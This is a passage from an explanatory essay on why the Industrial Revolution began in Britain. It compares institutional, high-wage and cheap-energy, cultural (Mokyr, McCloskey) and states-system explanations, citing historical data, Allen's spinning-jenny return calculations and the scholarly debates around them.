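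With only five trading countries, this result depends heavily on how Britain and the Netherlands differed from the other three. The researchers themselves scored the early rulers from historical encyclopedias, already knowing which countries had prospered. The five traders' average score had barely risen by 1700, although an average can conceal gains in two of the five. The Dutch had both Atlantic trade and limited government but did not industrialize first. The evidence explains why north-western Europe grew richer than Spain better than it explains why factories appeared in Britain.

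### The English patent system

Investment alone cannot sustain growth for long. Angeles (2011), in *Institutions, Property Rights, and Economic Development in Historical Perspective*, gives the example of a farming society that keeps accumulating ploughs and hoes but never invents fertilizer or tractors. The institutional explanation must therefore explain why people invented more, and patents are the obvious candidate.

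An English patent was originally a favor from the Crown. The Statute of Monopolies of 1624 outlawed the sale of monopolies over existing trades, but it still allowed the Crown to grant an inventor the sole right to a new invention for up to 14 years. The inventor had to petition the Crown and pay fees at a series of offices. Officials did not check whether the invention was new. To stop a competitor from copying the invention, the inventor had to sue, and the competitor could argue in court that the patent was invalid.

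A patent during the Industrial Revolution cost the equivalent of $37,000 in 1998 money, not counting any lawsuits. Few inventors profited from the system, and Parliament gave awards or pensions to some famous patent holders. Angeles also cites the economist Petra Moser's study of inventions shown at the world fairs of 1851 and 1876, which found that only 11 percent of the British inventions and 14 percent of the American ones had patents. Countries without patent laws, such as Switzerland, exhibited no fewer inventions per person and won more than their share of the medals.

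Patents could also hold back invention. James Watt used his to delay Jonathan Hornblower's development of a rival steam engine. The timing does not fit well either, because northern Italy had patents in the fifteenth century and the Netherlands in the sixteenth, while English inventors did not begin to take out many more patents until the 1760s.

Patents may have been important despite the figure of 11 percent. The figure comes from the end of the Industrial Revolution, and an average across all inventions may not reflect industries where machines were easy to copy. People may also have worked for a reward that few of them would get. But an inventor without a patent had a head start, since competitors needed time and skill to copy a new machine. Most improvements of the period were small and cheap to develop, so a head start may often have been a sufficient reward.

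### Was property already secure before 1688?

If investors before 1688 had feared losing their property, they would have demanded high returns to make up for the risk, and those returns should have fallen once the danger passed. But land and houses in England had returned about 5 percent a year since the mid-fifteenth century, and Angeles cites work by the economic historian Gregory Clark showing no notable change after the Glorious Revolution. The City of London's government could briefly borrow at 4 percent around 1680, so lenders' distrust of the king did not extend to every borrower in England.

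Even the government's interest rates fell later than North and Weingast's account suggests. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that these rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of war. They moved with Dutch rates, so at least some of the eventual fall probably had causes outside England. Britain also paid no less to borrow than European countries that protected property less well.

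North and Weingast's case does not depend on interest rates alone, because the government also borrowed many times more than before, much of it for longer periods. That is hard to explain unless lenders had become more willing to lend. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) defends the idea of a constitutional break but bases it on a different set of reforms. On the other side, Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, calls the English Bill of Rights of 1689 insignificant. This debate is largely about how the government gained its credit, but for the Industrial Revolution it matters more whether private investment became safer.

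Angeles argues that property had been fairly safe for centuries. English kings did seize it, as when Edward I expelled the Jews in 1290 and Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries in the 1530s, but they took it from groups that could not defend themselves. When Elizabeth I and James I needed money, they sold their own land, which they would hardly have done if they could have taken other people's. England had 6,082 mills in 1086, and their owners had to keep investing to maintain them because a mill lost about a tenth of its value each year. Printing presses cost between 4 and 10 years of a craftsman's wages, but they had spread to 205 European cities by 1500, about half a century after Gutenberg's invention.

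Taxes are just as hard to reconcile with the view that limited government left people with more of their earnings. Parliament made taxes more predictable, but it also raised them greatly. The central government took about 2 percent or less of English national income from the thirteenth century until 1688, and around 20 percent by the end of the eighteenth century.

Property rights in land were reasonably secure in China too. Under the Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644, families bought, sold and rented land under written contracts, and magistrates heard disputes about them. Secure land rights were therefore not enough to start an industrial revolution, though they may still have been necessary.

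Low returns on land don't show that it was safe to start a new industry. The Stuarts sold monopolies over profitable trades, so a merchant could lose his business to a royal favorite while farmland remained as safe as ever. But nobody has shown that removing this danger caused a surge of private investment after 1688. The timing is also a problem, because English productivity was already growing by then and machines didn't spread rapidly until about 70 years later.

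### Parliament's power to reorganize property

A narrower institutional claim fits this evidence better. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* argues that English property rights before 1688 were too strong and too tangled. Many people could block an improvement, and nobody had the authority to overrule them. After 1688 Parliament met every year, usually for more than 100 days, and had time to deal with these cases. It passed about 25 acts per session between 1660 and 1689, and around 200 by the late eighteenth century.

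In many farming villages, for example, each farmer worked narrow strips scattered across several large fields. Farmers could restore the soil with clover and turnips instead of leaving a field empty every third year, but a farmer who planted them alone could not keep the neighbors' animals out. Everyone had to switch together, so a single objector could stop the change. Enclosure acts replaced the strips and shared pastures with separate farms. Parliament at first required every affected landowner to agree. By the 1740s it accepted 90 percent, and later in the century 75 percent. It passed 3,682 of these acts between 1600 and 1815, nearly all after 1688.

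On family estates, a legal device called a strict settlement stopped an owner from selling or mortgaging land without the consent of an heir, who might be a child or not yet born. In one case the settlement did not include the right to cut timber, so the trees rotted for 67 years. Between 1689 and 1830, Parliament passed 3,233 acts that each loosened the rules for one estate, usually on condition that the heirs would benefit too. One of them, in 1695, let a family raise money against its land to build a large dock at Rotherhithe, near London, which opened in 1700.

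Roads were bad because local governments could not charge tolls and had little reason to make repairs. Parliament let groups of landowners and merchants, called turnpike trusts, take over a road, improve it and charge the people who used it. The trusts could also force owners to sell them land for new stretches. Travel speeds rose from about 2 miles an hour in 1700 to 8 in 1820, and by 1800 the cost of moving goods by road had fallen by about 40 percent. Cheaper transport gave manufacturers more customers, which made new machines more worthwhile. Parliament could likewise refuse to protect craftsmen and guilds from new machines.

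On this account, the Revolution of 1688 mattered because it gave England a Parliament that could rearrange property and that landowners trusted to do so. French and Spanish ministers attempted comparable reforms in the eighteenth century, but nobles, clergy and courts blocked them. This explanation is consistent with steady returns on land before and after 1688, and the number of acts rearranging property grew most in the decades when industry grew most.

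The institutional explanation also has weaknesses. Works in Progress judges that enclosure benefited most people, but landowners wrote the rules, and some villagers lost their rights to common land without adequate compensation. Growth may also have caused many of the reforms. The estate acts clustered around London and the industrializing north-west, where owners had the most to gain from putting land to a new use. Parliament may therefore have enlarged and prolonged a boom that was already under way by removing obstacles to it.

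## The high-wage and cheap-energy explanation

Secure property and good roads make it easier to build a machine, but a machine is worth building only if it saves more than it costs. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the machines of the Industrial Revolution paid for themselves in Britain and lost money elsewhere, because British workers were expensive and British coal was cheap. His explanation relies on induced innovation, which is invention aimed at saving whichever input is relatively expensive.

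### Expensive workers and cheap coal

In the late fifteenth century, building laborers earned about the same amount of silver in most of the cities with records in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (Allen, 2010). By the eighteenth century, British wages were among the highest in the world.

London wages were also high relative to the cost of living. Allen priced a bare subsistence budget of 1,940 calories a day, mostly from the cheapest local grain, with 5 kilograms of meat and 3 meters of cloth a year. A laborer who worked full time in eighteenth-century London or Amsterdam earned about four times the cost of keeping a family at this level. In Beijing, Delhi and much of central and southern Europe, laborers earned barely enough to cover that cost.

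The incentive to buy a machine depends on the wage relative to the cost of capital, which includes the price of equipment, interest and wear. This ratio was similar in England and France until about 1600, but by the eighteenth century it was up to two and a half times as high in England. Energy was also far cheaper on the British coalfields than in Paris or Beijing.

When British manufacturers copied the French method of making plate glass, the director of the French glassworks at Saint-Gobain could not see how they would compete. English workers ate plenty of meat and drank beer, while his own lived on soup and water. But coal cut English fuel costs to a sixth of the French level, which made up for the higher English wages.

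Allen traces both the high wages and the cheap energy to foreign trade, which he argues filled the cities and made workers scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, thought Atlantic trade mattered because it strengthened merchants against the king. As London grew from about 50,000 people in 1500 to a million in 1800, merchants had to bring firewood and charcoal from farther away. Most people disliked coal because its sulfur smelled foul and spoiled many products. By 1580, however, charcoal cost twice as much as coal for the same heat, and people began to redesign their equipment to burn coal.

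Pottery kilns show how fuel prices affected design. In England, where fuel was cheap, potters used kilns that cost little to build but wasted fuel by letting the hot air escape through a hole in the top. Fuel was more expensive in China, so potters there paid more for kilns that saved it by passing the hot air through a series of chambers.

### What a spinning jenny saved

James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver who could not read or write, built the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s. A woman at a spinning wheel drew out and twisted one thread at a time. The jenny had a row of spindles driven by a single wheel, and a sliding bar that drew out all the threads at once. Early models had 12 spindles, but 24 soon became standard for home use.

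Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculates whether a woman who spun at home would have gained by buying one. The annual rate of return r is the interest rate at which ten years of savings exactly repay the purchase price J:

J = Σ (w · ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, summed over years t = 1 to 10

Here w is a full day's pay, ΔL is the number of days of labor saved each year, and m is the yearly cost of repairs. The labor saved is:

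ΔL = Y · D · (1 − 1/P)

Y is the number of days a year on which the woman spins, D is the fraction of a full day she works, and P is her hourly output on the jenny relative to the wheel. Allen sets Y at 250 and D at 0.4, because most women fitted spinning around other work. He sets P at 3. Yarn that took 100 full days at the wheel would then take 33 on the jenny, saving 67 days.

In the table, d stands for pence, with 12 to the shilling, and there are 20 sous to the French livre.

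| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a 24-spindle jenny | 70 shillings (840d) | 140 livres (2,800 sous) |
| Full day's pay for a spinner | 6.25d | 9 sous |
| Price of the jenny in days' pay | 134 | 311 |
| Days of labor saved per year | 67 | 67 |
| Value of that labor | 417d | 600 sous |
| Yearly repairs | 84d | 280 sous |
| Net saving per year | 333d | 320 sous |
| Annual rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

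Both women save the same amount of time, but the Frenchwoman's time is worth much less relative to the price of the machine. Allen had no jenny prices for India, so he estimated one from the general cost of capital goods there. The result is a loss of 5.2 percent a year, so the buyer would have recovered only about three quarters of the price. He warns that the Indian figures are conjectural.

The European figures also involve some guesswork. Allen found prices only for larger workshop jennies and halved them. He based the cost of repairs, and partly the assumed ten-year life, on a hand-operated spinning machine that Indian planners promoted in the 1950s. When he varied the working hours and the gain in output, the English return ranged from 12 to 59 percent. The French return reached 15 percent, roughly what other investments paid, only in the most favorable case.

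The numbers of jennies in use fit his conclusion. Britain reportedly had about 20,000 in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-aided factories. A French government inspector had obtained a jenny from Lancashire in 1771 and officials had promoted it, so ignorance of the machine cannot explain the difference.

Allen then extends the argument from using machines to inventing them. Hargreaves spent about three years perfecting the jenny with money from a local merchant, and Allen doubts that the work cost more than £500. Investors in France or India had no reason to pay for that work if nobody there would have used the machine. Allen also treats the jenny as evidence against the institutional explanation, since mobs repeatedly destroyed Hargreaves's machines and he failed to secure his patent rights.

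### How the steam engine spread beyond the coalfields

The jenny was powered by hand, so Allen uses the steam engine to support the cheap-energy half of his argument. Scientists in Italy, Germany and France had worked out that the atmosphere has weight and that condensing steam leaves a vacuum. Thomas Newcomen, an Englishman, used both facts in 1712 to build an engine that pumped water out of mines. It burned so much fuel that it was most practical at coal mines, which could run it on waste coal that nobody would buy. Britain had the most coal mines to drain, so it had the most reason to develop the engine.

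In 1727, a pumping engine burned 44 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. By 1847, after improvements by John Smeaton, James Watt and many others, the best engines needed only 3 pounds. Many of the later gains came from Cornwall, where the tin and copper mines had to ship in their coal and so had good reason to save it. Even where coal cost 14 times as much as at a British coalfield, fuel for an 1847 engine would have been cheaper than fuel for a 1727 engine at the coalfield.

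In Allen's account, the first version of most major inventions barely covered its costs in Britain and lost money elsewhere. British engineers then spent decades reducing the labor, capital and fuel each invention needed, until it was profitable even where wages were low or coal was expensive. Other countries could then skip the early models and adopt the best one. The spinning mule, for example, combined the jenny with rollers from another machine, and improved versions were in use in many countries by the mid-nineteenth century.

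This explains why foreigners waited, but other explanations fit the same delay. France, for example, changed many of its laws and institutions between 1789 and 1850, which may have made factories easier to set up.

### Coal as a substitute for land

The historian E. A. Wrigley gave coal a larger role than Allen does. Before coal, nearly all heat came from burning plants, and plants also fed the people and animals that supplied muscle power. Food, firewood, timber, wool and fodder for horses therefore competed for the same land. An economy could grow only until it had used what the soil produced each year. Coal removed this limit on heat, because it stores energy from millions of years of plant growth and a mine takes up little land.

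Wrigley estimated that replacing coal with wood would have taken about 4 million acres of managed woodland in 1750, 11 million in 1800 and 48 million in 1850, because an acre yields about as much heat each year as a ton of coal. England has only about 32 million acres, so by 1850 even covering the whole country with woodland would not have been enough.

In the Malthusian model, coal acts like extra land. A one-time increase in land would have raised incomes only temporarily, but the supply of coal kept growing. Between 1800 and 1850 it increased more than fourfold, while England's population roughly doubled.

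The acreage measures how much heat the British came to get from coal, but they would have lost less than that without it, because they could have burned less fuel, imported more iron and built more mills on rivers, like the silk mill at Derby, which a water wheel had powered since about 1720. Coal had been available for centuries, so its availability alone cannot explain why people began to use so much of it when they did. Allen's account of London's growth and the rising price of wood helps explain the timing. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz, who compares Europe with China, treats coal and colonies as two ways around a shortage of land.

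### Why more workers could mean fewer machines

Under the scale explanation, every extra person adds to the flow of ideas. In Allen's account, extra workers can also weaken the incentive to invent, because they hold down wages and so make saving labor less profitable. The same could happen when AI makes labor cheap.

In the mid-eighteenth century, Bengal produced about 85 million pounds of cotton a year, while Britain imported only about 3 million pounds of raw cotton to spin. If everyone who did a job were equally likely to improve it, we would expect the spinning jenny to have come from Bengal. China had a machine for spinning hemp in the thirteenth century, but it never came into general use and later disappeared. Allen thinks continuing to spin by hand may have been a sensible response to low wages.

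The number of people still matters in his account, as a source of customers. Because the design of a machine is nonrival, its development cost can be spread over every copy. If the jenny cost £500 to develop, that came to sixpence for each of the 20,000 in use by 1788. The Dutch also had high wages, but they had no cotton industry and so no use for a jenny.

High wages alone were not enough to start an industrial revolution. English workers were also expensive after the Black Death, yet none followed. Allen answers that later inventors had more knowledge and skill. About 6 percent of English adults could sign their names in 1500, compared with 53 percent in 1800, and the science behind the steam engine dated from the seventeenth century. His theory therefore explains which inventions were worth pursuing better than it explains why people were able to make them.

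### Did English builders earn less than the records suggest?

Allen's international comparisons depend heavily on records of building work. The economic historian Judy Stephenson argued that the London records show what contractors charged their clients, which was more than the workers received. Allen (2018) reports in *Spinning their Wheels* that Stephenson used one contractor's accounts to infer that London workers earned up to 30 percent less than the usual figures.

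Allen replies that his figures for craftsmen match what the masters in her sample earned. Journeymen, who ranked below them, earned 15 percent less, so averaging the two groups would lower his series by only 8 percent. The same reasoning gives a reduction of 17 percent for laborers. He adds that most builders were paid by the piece and may have earned more than these daily figures.

Even if the full 30 percent reduction applied to English wages generally, the ratio of wages to the price of capital in England would still be about 1.75 times the French level, down from about 2.5 times. In practice the ratio would fall less, because lower wages would also make machines and buildings cheaper.

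Diet and height also support the view that the English were relatively well paid. Wheat, which cost more than oats or barley, rose from 20 percent of the grain in English bread in 1688 to 62.5 percent in 1764. English men in the eighteenth century averaged 169 to 172 centimeters tall, compared with 163 for emigrants from southern China and 157 for Japanese soldiers. Height reflects disease and ancestry as well as food, so it is only a rough guide to wages.

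### Were spinners well paid?

Women and children did nearly all the hand spinning, so male builders' wages are a poor guide to how much a jenny saved in wages. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, gathered about 2,500 observations of spinners' pay from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century. Most spinners earned only 3d or 4d a day, whereas Allen's series had their pay rising from 6d in 1700 to 8d in 1750 and 12d in the early 1770s, near the time of the great spinning inventions.

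Humphries and Schneider trace many of the high figures to pamphleteers promoting a cause and to travelers who described unusually hard-working women. Allen had assumed that a full-time spinner could produce a pound of yarn a day. In the account books, 2.5 pounds a week was more typical. One regular spinner, Widow Watson, delivered 63 pounds over 32 weeks in 1758 and 1759.

Allen replies that most of these women worked part time. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40 percent of full time, and 40 percent of 8d is 3.2d, which matches the new records. He also objects that many of the records come from charities, workhouses and spinning schools, whose workers were likely to be slow. Spinners spun an average of more than 10 pounds a week at a workshop in Newbury, which he considers the one commercial business among the main sources on output.

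Humphries and Schneider answer in *Losing the Thread* that the Newbury workshop also began as a charity and made low-grade yarn. More importantly, employers paid by the pound of yarn and had little reason to care how long the work took. The piece rate was therefore the cost that might have encouraged them to mechanize, and it fell slightly over the long run when adjusted for the cost of living. Employers may have kept it low by acting together. In Suffolk, they agreed on spinning rates at an annual meeting.

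This evidence seriously weakens Allen's claim that rising pay explains the timing of the jenny, and his own 2018 series leaves out the 12d peak. The evidence weakens his comparison with France less, because all the new records are British. Testing that comparison would require similar records of payments to French spinners.

Low pay is also a poor explanation for the jenny. Some machines let employers replace men with lower-paid women and children, but women operated both the spinning wheel and the early jenny, so lower wages reduced the savings from using a jenny.

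### Would the jenny have paid in France?

The dispute over working hours also affects the French result. Allen's equation multiplies daily pay by days worked, so an Englishwoman who earned only 3.5d but spun full time would have gained more from a jenny than the part-time spinner in his example. But a Frenchwoman who spun full time at 9 sous a day would also have earned a high return, about 42 percent with Allen's other figures unchanged.

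Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, challenged another of Allen's assumptions, that a spinner who bought a jenny would make the same amount of yarn as before in fewer hours. They thought it more realistic that she would work the same hours and make more yarn, and found that the jenny would then have been profitable in both countries.

This choice makes a large difference with Allen's French figures. Suppose the woman still works the equivalent of 100 full days, triples her output and sells it all at the old price. She then gains 1,800 sous a year in earnings instead of 600 sous' worth of saved time, and her return is about 54 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

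Allen accepted that this scenario was more realistic and rebuilt his model. Spinning more yarn also requires more work before and after spinning, such as carding, which straightens the raw fibers, and reeling, which winds the finished yarn. Once he included this work, he again found that the jenny was profitable in England but not in France.

In another paper, Gragnolati and colleagues also conclude that only England could profitably adopt the jenny for some time, but they give demand a larger role. The machine was profitable only if sales grew enough to cover its purchase price, and at first only English sales did. Market size may therefore have mattered as much as wages. The jenny's slow spread in France is well established, but Allen's precise rates of return depend too heavily on his assumptions to prove that wages caused it.

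### Expensive workers or productive workers?

High wages do not always make labor expensive. If an English nailmaker earns 15 pence a day and makes 150 nails, while a French one earns 10 pence and makes 100, each nail costs the same in wages. The English employer therefore has no more reason than the French one to save labor.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, restates this objection in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026). He argues that British workers earned more because they produced more. They had eaten better as children, and British soldiers were on average two inches taller than French ones. They were also better trained, because a young man in England could choose his master in a competitive market, while guilds tightly controlled apprenticeship on the Continent.

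Machines might still have been more profitable in Britain, because more productive workers may also get more out of a machine. But then the workers' skill would explain both the profit and the high wages. Allen agrees that Britain had unusually capable workers and engineers, but he attributes this largely to trade and the growth of cities, which made literacy and arithmetic worth paying for. Wages and skills did not always go together across English counties, so comparing counties can test the two views better than comparing national averages.

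## The cultural explanation: Enlightenment, useful knowledge and skilled craftsmen

Expensive workers and cheap coal gave the British reasons to want new machines, but somebody had to know how to design and build them. Joel Mokyr mainly tries to explain where that ability came from. He argues that European scholars came to believe they could improve people's lives by studying nature, and that in Britain their findings reached craftsmen who could use them.

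### Knowing why and knowing how

In *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, Mokyr (2004) includes both propositional and prescriptive knowledge in useful knowledge. Propositional knowledge is what people know about nature, whether they learned it from science or from years at a forge. Prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of techniques, which he treats as sets of instructions, like recipes.

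A technique can work even if nobody knows why. In *Innovation as economic history*, a reappraisal of Mokyr's work, Nuvolari (2026) gives the example of James Lind, who recommended citrus fruit against scurvy in the eighteenth century, long before anyone knew about vitamin C. A ship's surgeon who followed Lind's advice could cure his patients but could not work out which other foods would help. Mokyr thinks most technology before 1750 was like this. People practiced "iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science, mining without geology", so an invention such as the mechanical clock led to a few improvements and then progress stalled.

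Knowing why a technique works makes it easier to improve, and better techniques give scientists new instruments and puzzles. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) describes how Joseph Jackson Lister corrected the blurring and false colors of early microscopes in 1830. Scientists could then see bacteria clearly, which helped them work out what causes infectious disease.

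The text of the lecture came out in July 2026. In passages quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Mokyr argues that growth from saving, trade or better institutions eventually slows, because each further step brings a smaller gain. He adds that growth from technology would slow too if people picked the easiest inventions first, but advances in science make harder ones possible. In Kremer's idea production function, this roughly means that φ, the effect of existing knowledge on the search for more, rose in the eighteenth century. Growth could then have sped up even with a constant population.

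### How theory and experiment improved the waterwheel

Waterwheels were a major source of power in the eighteenth century, but traditional ones captured only about 30 to 40 percent of the water's energy. Builders improved them by changing a part and seeing whether the wheel ran better. Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, describes how this changed.

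Mathematicians such as Leonhard Euler tried to calculate the best water wheel design from the laws of physics. Their early predictions were usually wrong because nobody yet had a full theory of moving water, but their disagreements gave engineers specific questions to test. The English engineer John Smeaton ran systematic experiments on scale models to measure which design worked best under which conditions, and was less interested in why. His results and those of other engineers then helped the theorists improve the science.

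Smeaton's wheels, and later ones that drew on French theoretical work of the 1760s, captured 60 to 80 percent of the water's energy. A mill that had drawn 4 horsepower from a stream could now draw about 8. Mokyr therefore treats Smeaton, rather than James Watt, as the typical figure of the period.

Theory could also mislead. Followers of Aristotle believed that a vacuum is impossible, which implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height, but suction pumps fail above about 10 meters. Smeaton and his contemporaries were better at testing theories, so a wrong prediction did less damage and could even be useful.

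### The belief in progress and the cost of finding things out

The Romans never made spectacles, even though they had glass, educated Romans could read, and the philosopher Seneca noticed that a glass of water magnifies whatever is behind it. In his Conversations with Tyler interview, Mokyr says this was partly because Roman scholars despised manual work and did not talk to artisans. They also had no idea that research could keep making life better.

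Mokyr dates this idea to Europe in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. He gives much credit to the English philosopher Francis Bacon, who urged scholars to gather knowledge systematically and use it to make people more prosperous. From the sixteenth century, scholars in different countries exchanged and criticized one another's ideas in a loose network called the Republic of Letters.

Printing had lowered what Mokyr calls access costs. To use someone else's knowledge, a person has to find out whether an answer exists, locate it, learn it and check that it is right. Lectures on Newton's physics, encyclopedias and clubs such as the Lunar Society of Birmingham made all of this easier in the eighteenth century. In 1735 Martin Clare published a book on pumps, siphons and engines, and promised in the subtitle that it "may be understood by the Unlearned". Mokyr calls this effort to expand and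 spread useful knowledge the Industrial Enlightenment.

Access costs also matter for the scale explanation. Ideas are nonrival, but a miller cannot use a design he has never heard of. If a million people are split evenly among a hundred isolated valleys, each valley can draw on the ideas of only 10,000 people. Once roads and books connect the valleys, everyone can draw on the ideas of a million. For each valley, this is like a hundredfold increase in population, even though the total population has not changed.

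### Apprentices and mechanics

Mokyr distinguishes macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without a clear precedent, from microinventions, the small improvements that make them practical. He thinks macroinventions depend heavily on luck and could have happened in many places. Britain's advantage was in improving them, which took skilled engineers, instrument makers and millwrights.

Britain had no engineering schools, so skilled mechanics learned as apprentices, and a master who taught badly risked losing his apprentices to a competitor. Mokyr argues that this open market, which guilds restricted on the Continent, made English mechanics more adaptable. He also argues that inventors would have achieved little without people to install, run and repair their machines. By the mid-eighteenth century, Continental buyers of complicated equipment knew they needed an English engineer to run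 it. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating but could not enforce the ban.

The demand for English engineers shows that they were good with the new machines. It is weaker evidence that they were more skilled before those machines existed, because they may have learned by working with them. Comparing English counties before and after they industrialized can help show whether the skill came first. The argument from skill is also only partly cultural, because Mokyr himself calls apprenticeship an institution, and it depended on the weakness of English guilds.

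The British government helped by siding firmly with inventors when workers smashed machines. Nuvolari reports Mokyr's view that this was exceptional, because rulers elsewhere in Europe were more willing to compromise with the rioters.

### A few percent of the population

In an interview, City Journal's *The Future Economy*, Mokyr credits progress to roughly the top 2 or 3 percent of people rather than the population at large. He means those who are exceptionally good at what they do, including mechanics as well as scholars. Economists call this group's abilities upper-tail human capital. In *Bottom up or top down*, Mokyr (2017) argues that the great inventions needed both the ideas of a small intellectual elite and the dexterity of a small elite of craftsmen. The seventeenth-century scientist Robert Hooke similarly wanted to investigate nature with "a Cortesian army, well-disciplined and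 regulated, though their numbers be but small", a reference to the force with which Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztecs.

Literacy rates fit this view. Scandinavians were among the most literate people in Europe in the late eighteenth century but industrialized late, while British literacy was unremarkable by European standards.

The scale explanation is compatible with a small creative minority producing most inventions. If 3 percent of every population belongs to this minority, doubling the population doubles the number of inventors, and Kremer's model still works. Mokyr, however, thinks training and culture determine how large the minority is and how much it achieves. A country of 10 million people with 3 percent in this group would have 300,000 members, more than the 200,000 in a country of 100 million with 0.2 percent. Even a large group might invent little if its scholars and artisans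 never met, as in Mokyr's account of Rome.

### Dignity for merchants and inventors

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey places the cultural change in society as a whole. In three books published between 2006 and 2016, she argues that people in north-western Europe began to talk about work, profit and industry with respect, and that this new respect for commerce made the region rich. In the subtitle of the last book, she credits ideas, "not Capital or Institutions".

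A successful clothmaker's son who can win respect only by becoming a landowner or an army officer will probably take the family's money and talent out of business. If his neighbors admire manufacturers instead, he has more reason to build a second mill, and they have less reason to stop him.

The Dutch case is a problem for this theory. Dutch merchants enjoyed high standing in the seventeenth century, yet the Netherlands did not industrialize first, so respect for commerce may have been necessary but was not enough.

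### What English books reveal

Historians can find quotations to support almost any account of what people believed, so several economists have turned to counting words. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) analyzed 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. According to their 2024 draft, they used an algorithm to group words that often appear together into 60 topics. They used these topics to score each book on how much it used the language of science, religion or political economy (government, law and trade). They also measured how often each book used any of seven words for progress, such as "improvement" and "advance". To identify industrial language, they used the indexes of Victorian machinery handbooks.

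Books that mixed the languages of science and political economy used more words for progress during the Enlightenment. Books with a lot of industrial language also did so from the eighteenth century, especially if they mixed science and political economy too. Purely scientific books did not. The researchers take this as evidence that the belief in progress appeared in practical works that literate artisans might read, such as Clare's book on pumps.

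The method measures vocabulary, which is an imperfect guide to subject or belief. For example, it rated Newton's *Principia* the most religious of 16 famous works. The dates also changed between versions. In the 2023 draft, which used 173,031 works, scientific and religious language separated and industrial books became more progress-oriented from the seventeenth century onward. In the published version, the separation dates to the mid-eighteenth century and the change in industrial books to the eighteenth. The later dates leave less time for the change in language to have caused the Industrial Revolution, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that it did.

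They did not test McCloskey's theory directly either. They note that it implies more progress-oriented writing on political economy in general, but they found the clearest rise in works that combined political economy with science. This fits Mokyr's account better, although counting the word "improvement" measures respect for merchants poorly.

Koschnick tested the feedback between theory and practice using about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles in this period averaged about 55 words, so they serve as short summaries. Koschnick used a language model to class a title as innovative if it resembled later titles in its field more than earlier ones, and to estimate how much scientific titles drew on practical works and practical titles on science.

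In the early seventeenth century, titles that drew more on the other kind of knowledge were no more innovative than the rest, and sometimes less, but from around 1740 they were more innovative. Titles that drew on unrelated fields such as poetry and drama showed no such gain. The timing closely matches Mokyr's prediction, but the measure is very noisy. For patents from 1720 to 1799, its correlation with how often later writers cited the patent was only 0.02. Titles also contain little evidence of skills that craftsmen never wrote down.

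### How much did inventors owe to science?

For a long time, most historians thought science contributed very little to the inventions of the Industrial Revolution. The historian Donald Cardwell wrote that the textile machines contained nothing "that would have puzzled Archimedes", and Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, could not read. With the steam engine, some of the influence went from technology to science, since thermodynamics grew out of debates about how well different engines performed. But chemistry directly helped some industries, and science gave craftsmen methods of precise measurement and experiment.

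Mokyr accepts that the discoveries of seventeenth-century science contributed little directly to many key inventions, but he argues that science is only one part of useful knowledge, which also includes craft experience and even folk knowledge. Under so broad a definition, every invention depends on useful knowledge, so no invention could count against the theory. The theory is easier to test as a claim about how inventors worked, as with Smeaton's models, or about what they drew on, as in Koschnick's study.

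Gregory Clark complained that Mokyr's 2009 book *The Enlightened Economy* returned to an older, casual kind of history that could not be tested. Nuvolari answers that the book's broad narrative supplied hypotheses that other researchers have since tested.

### Did progress create the belief in progress?

People who see better roads and bigger harvests are likely to write more about improvement. Bouscasse and colleagues found productivity growth in England from 1600, while the published text analysis dates the change in industrial books to the eighteenth century. If those dates are right, a widespread belief in progress cannot have started the growth, though it may have helped speed it up and keep it going.

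Mokyr can answer that growth before 1750 came mostly from trade and better institutions, and that technology became its main source only later. Data on total factor productivity cannot easily settle this, because productivity also rises when improved markets put land and labor to better use. His theory is therefore a better explanation of why growth lasted than of why it began.

### Why Britain, and why an Enlightenment at all?

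The Enlightenment stretched from Scotland to southern Italy and Russia, and both France and the Netherlands had their own versions, so it cannot by itself explain why Britain industrialized first. Mokyr answers that the British version was more practical. Scholars and craftsmen met in learned societies, workshops and coffeehouses, while in many other countries they had less contact. This answer would be circular if the only evidence were that Britain industrialized, but Nuvolari cites work by James Dowey, who counts learned societies, libraries and similar bodies in each English county and finds more invention in counties that had more of them.

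Watt attributed his firm's success to "the accurate philosophy of the last age" but also to Britain's wealth, enterprising spirit and declining attachment to old customs. In another time or country, he thought, he and his partner might have been "mere theorists". Nuvolari likewise suggests that Mokyr's and Allen's explanations may complement each other, because a machine had to be both possible to build and profitable to use.

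Critics also object that crediting the Enlightenment leaves open what caused the Enlightenment itself. In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr lists four conditions for producing useful knowledge: rewards for original thinkers, open competition among ideas, freedom to move, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent. He thinks Europe increasingly met them between 1450 and 1750. All four depend partly on institutions, and Mokyr traces them largely to Europe's division into rival states, which meant that an idea that failed in one country could still succeed in another.

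## The states-system explanation: political division and competition in Europe

After the western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, no ruler ever again controlled most of Europe. The economic historian Eric Jones called the result the states system and argued that it helped make Europe rich. A king who banned a book or a machine could stop it only within his own borders, and if a neighbor profited from it, he had a reason to allow it too. The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth century, when the historian Edward Gibbon counted twelve kingdoms, three republics and many smaller states in Europe, and thought that in peacetime their rivalry sped up the progress of knowledge and industry.

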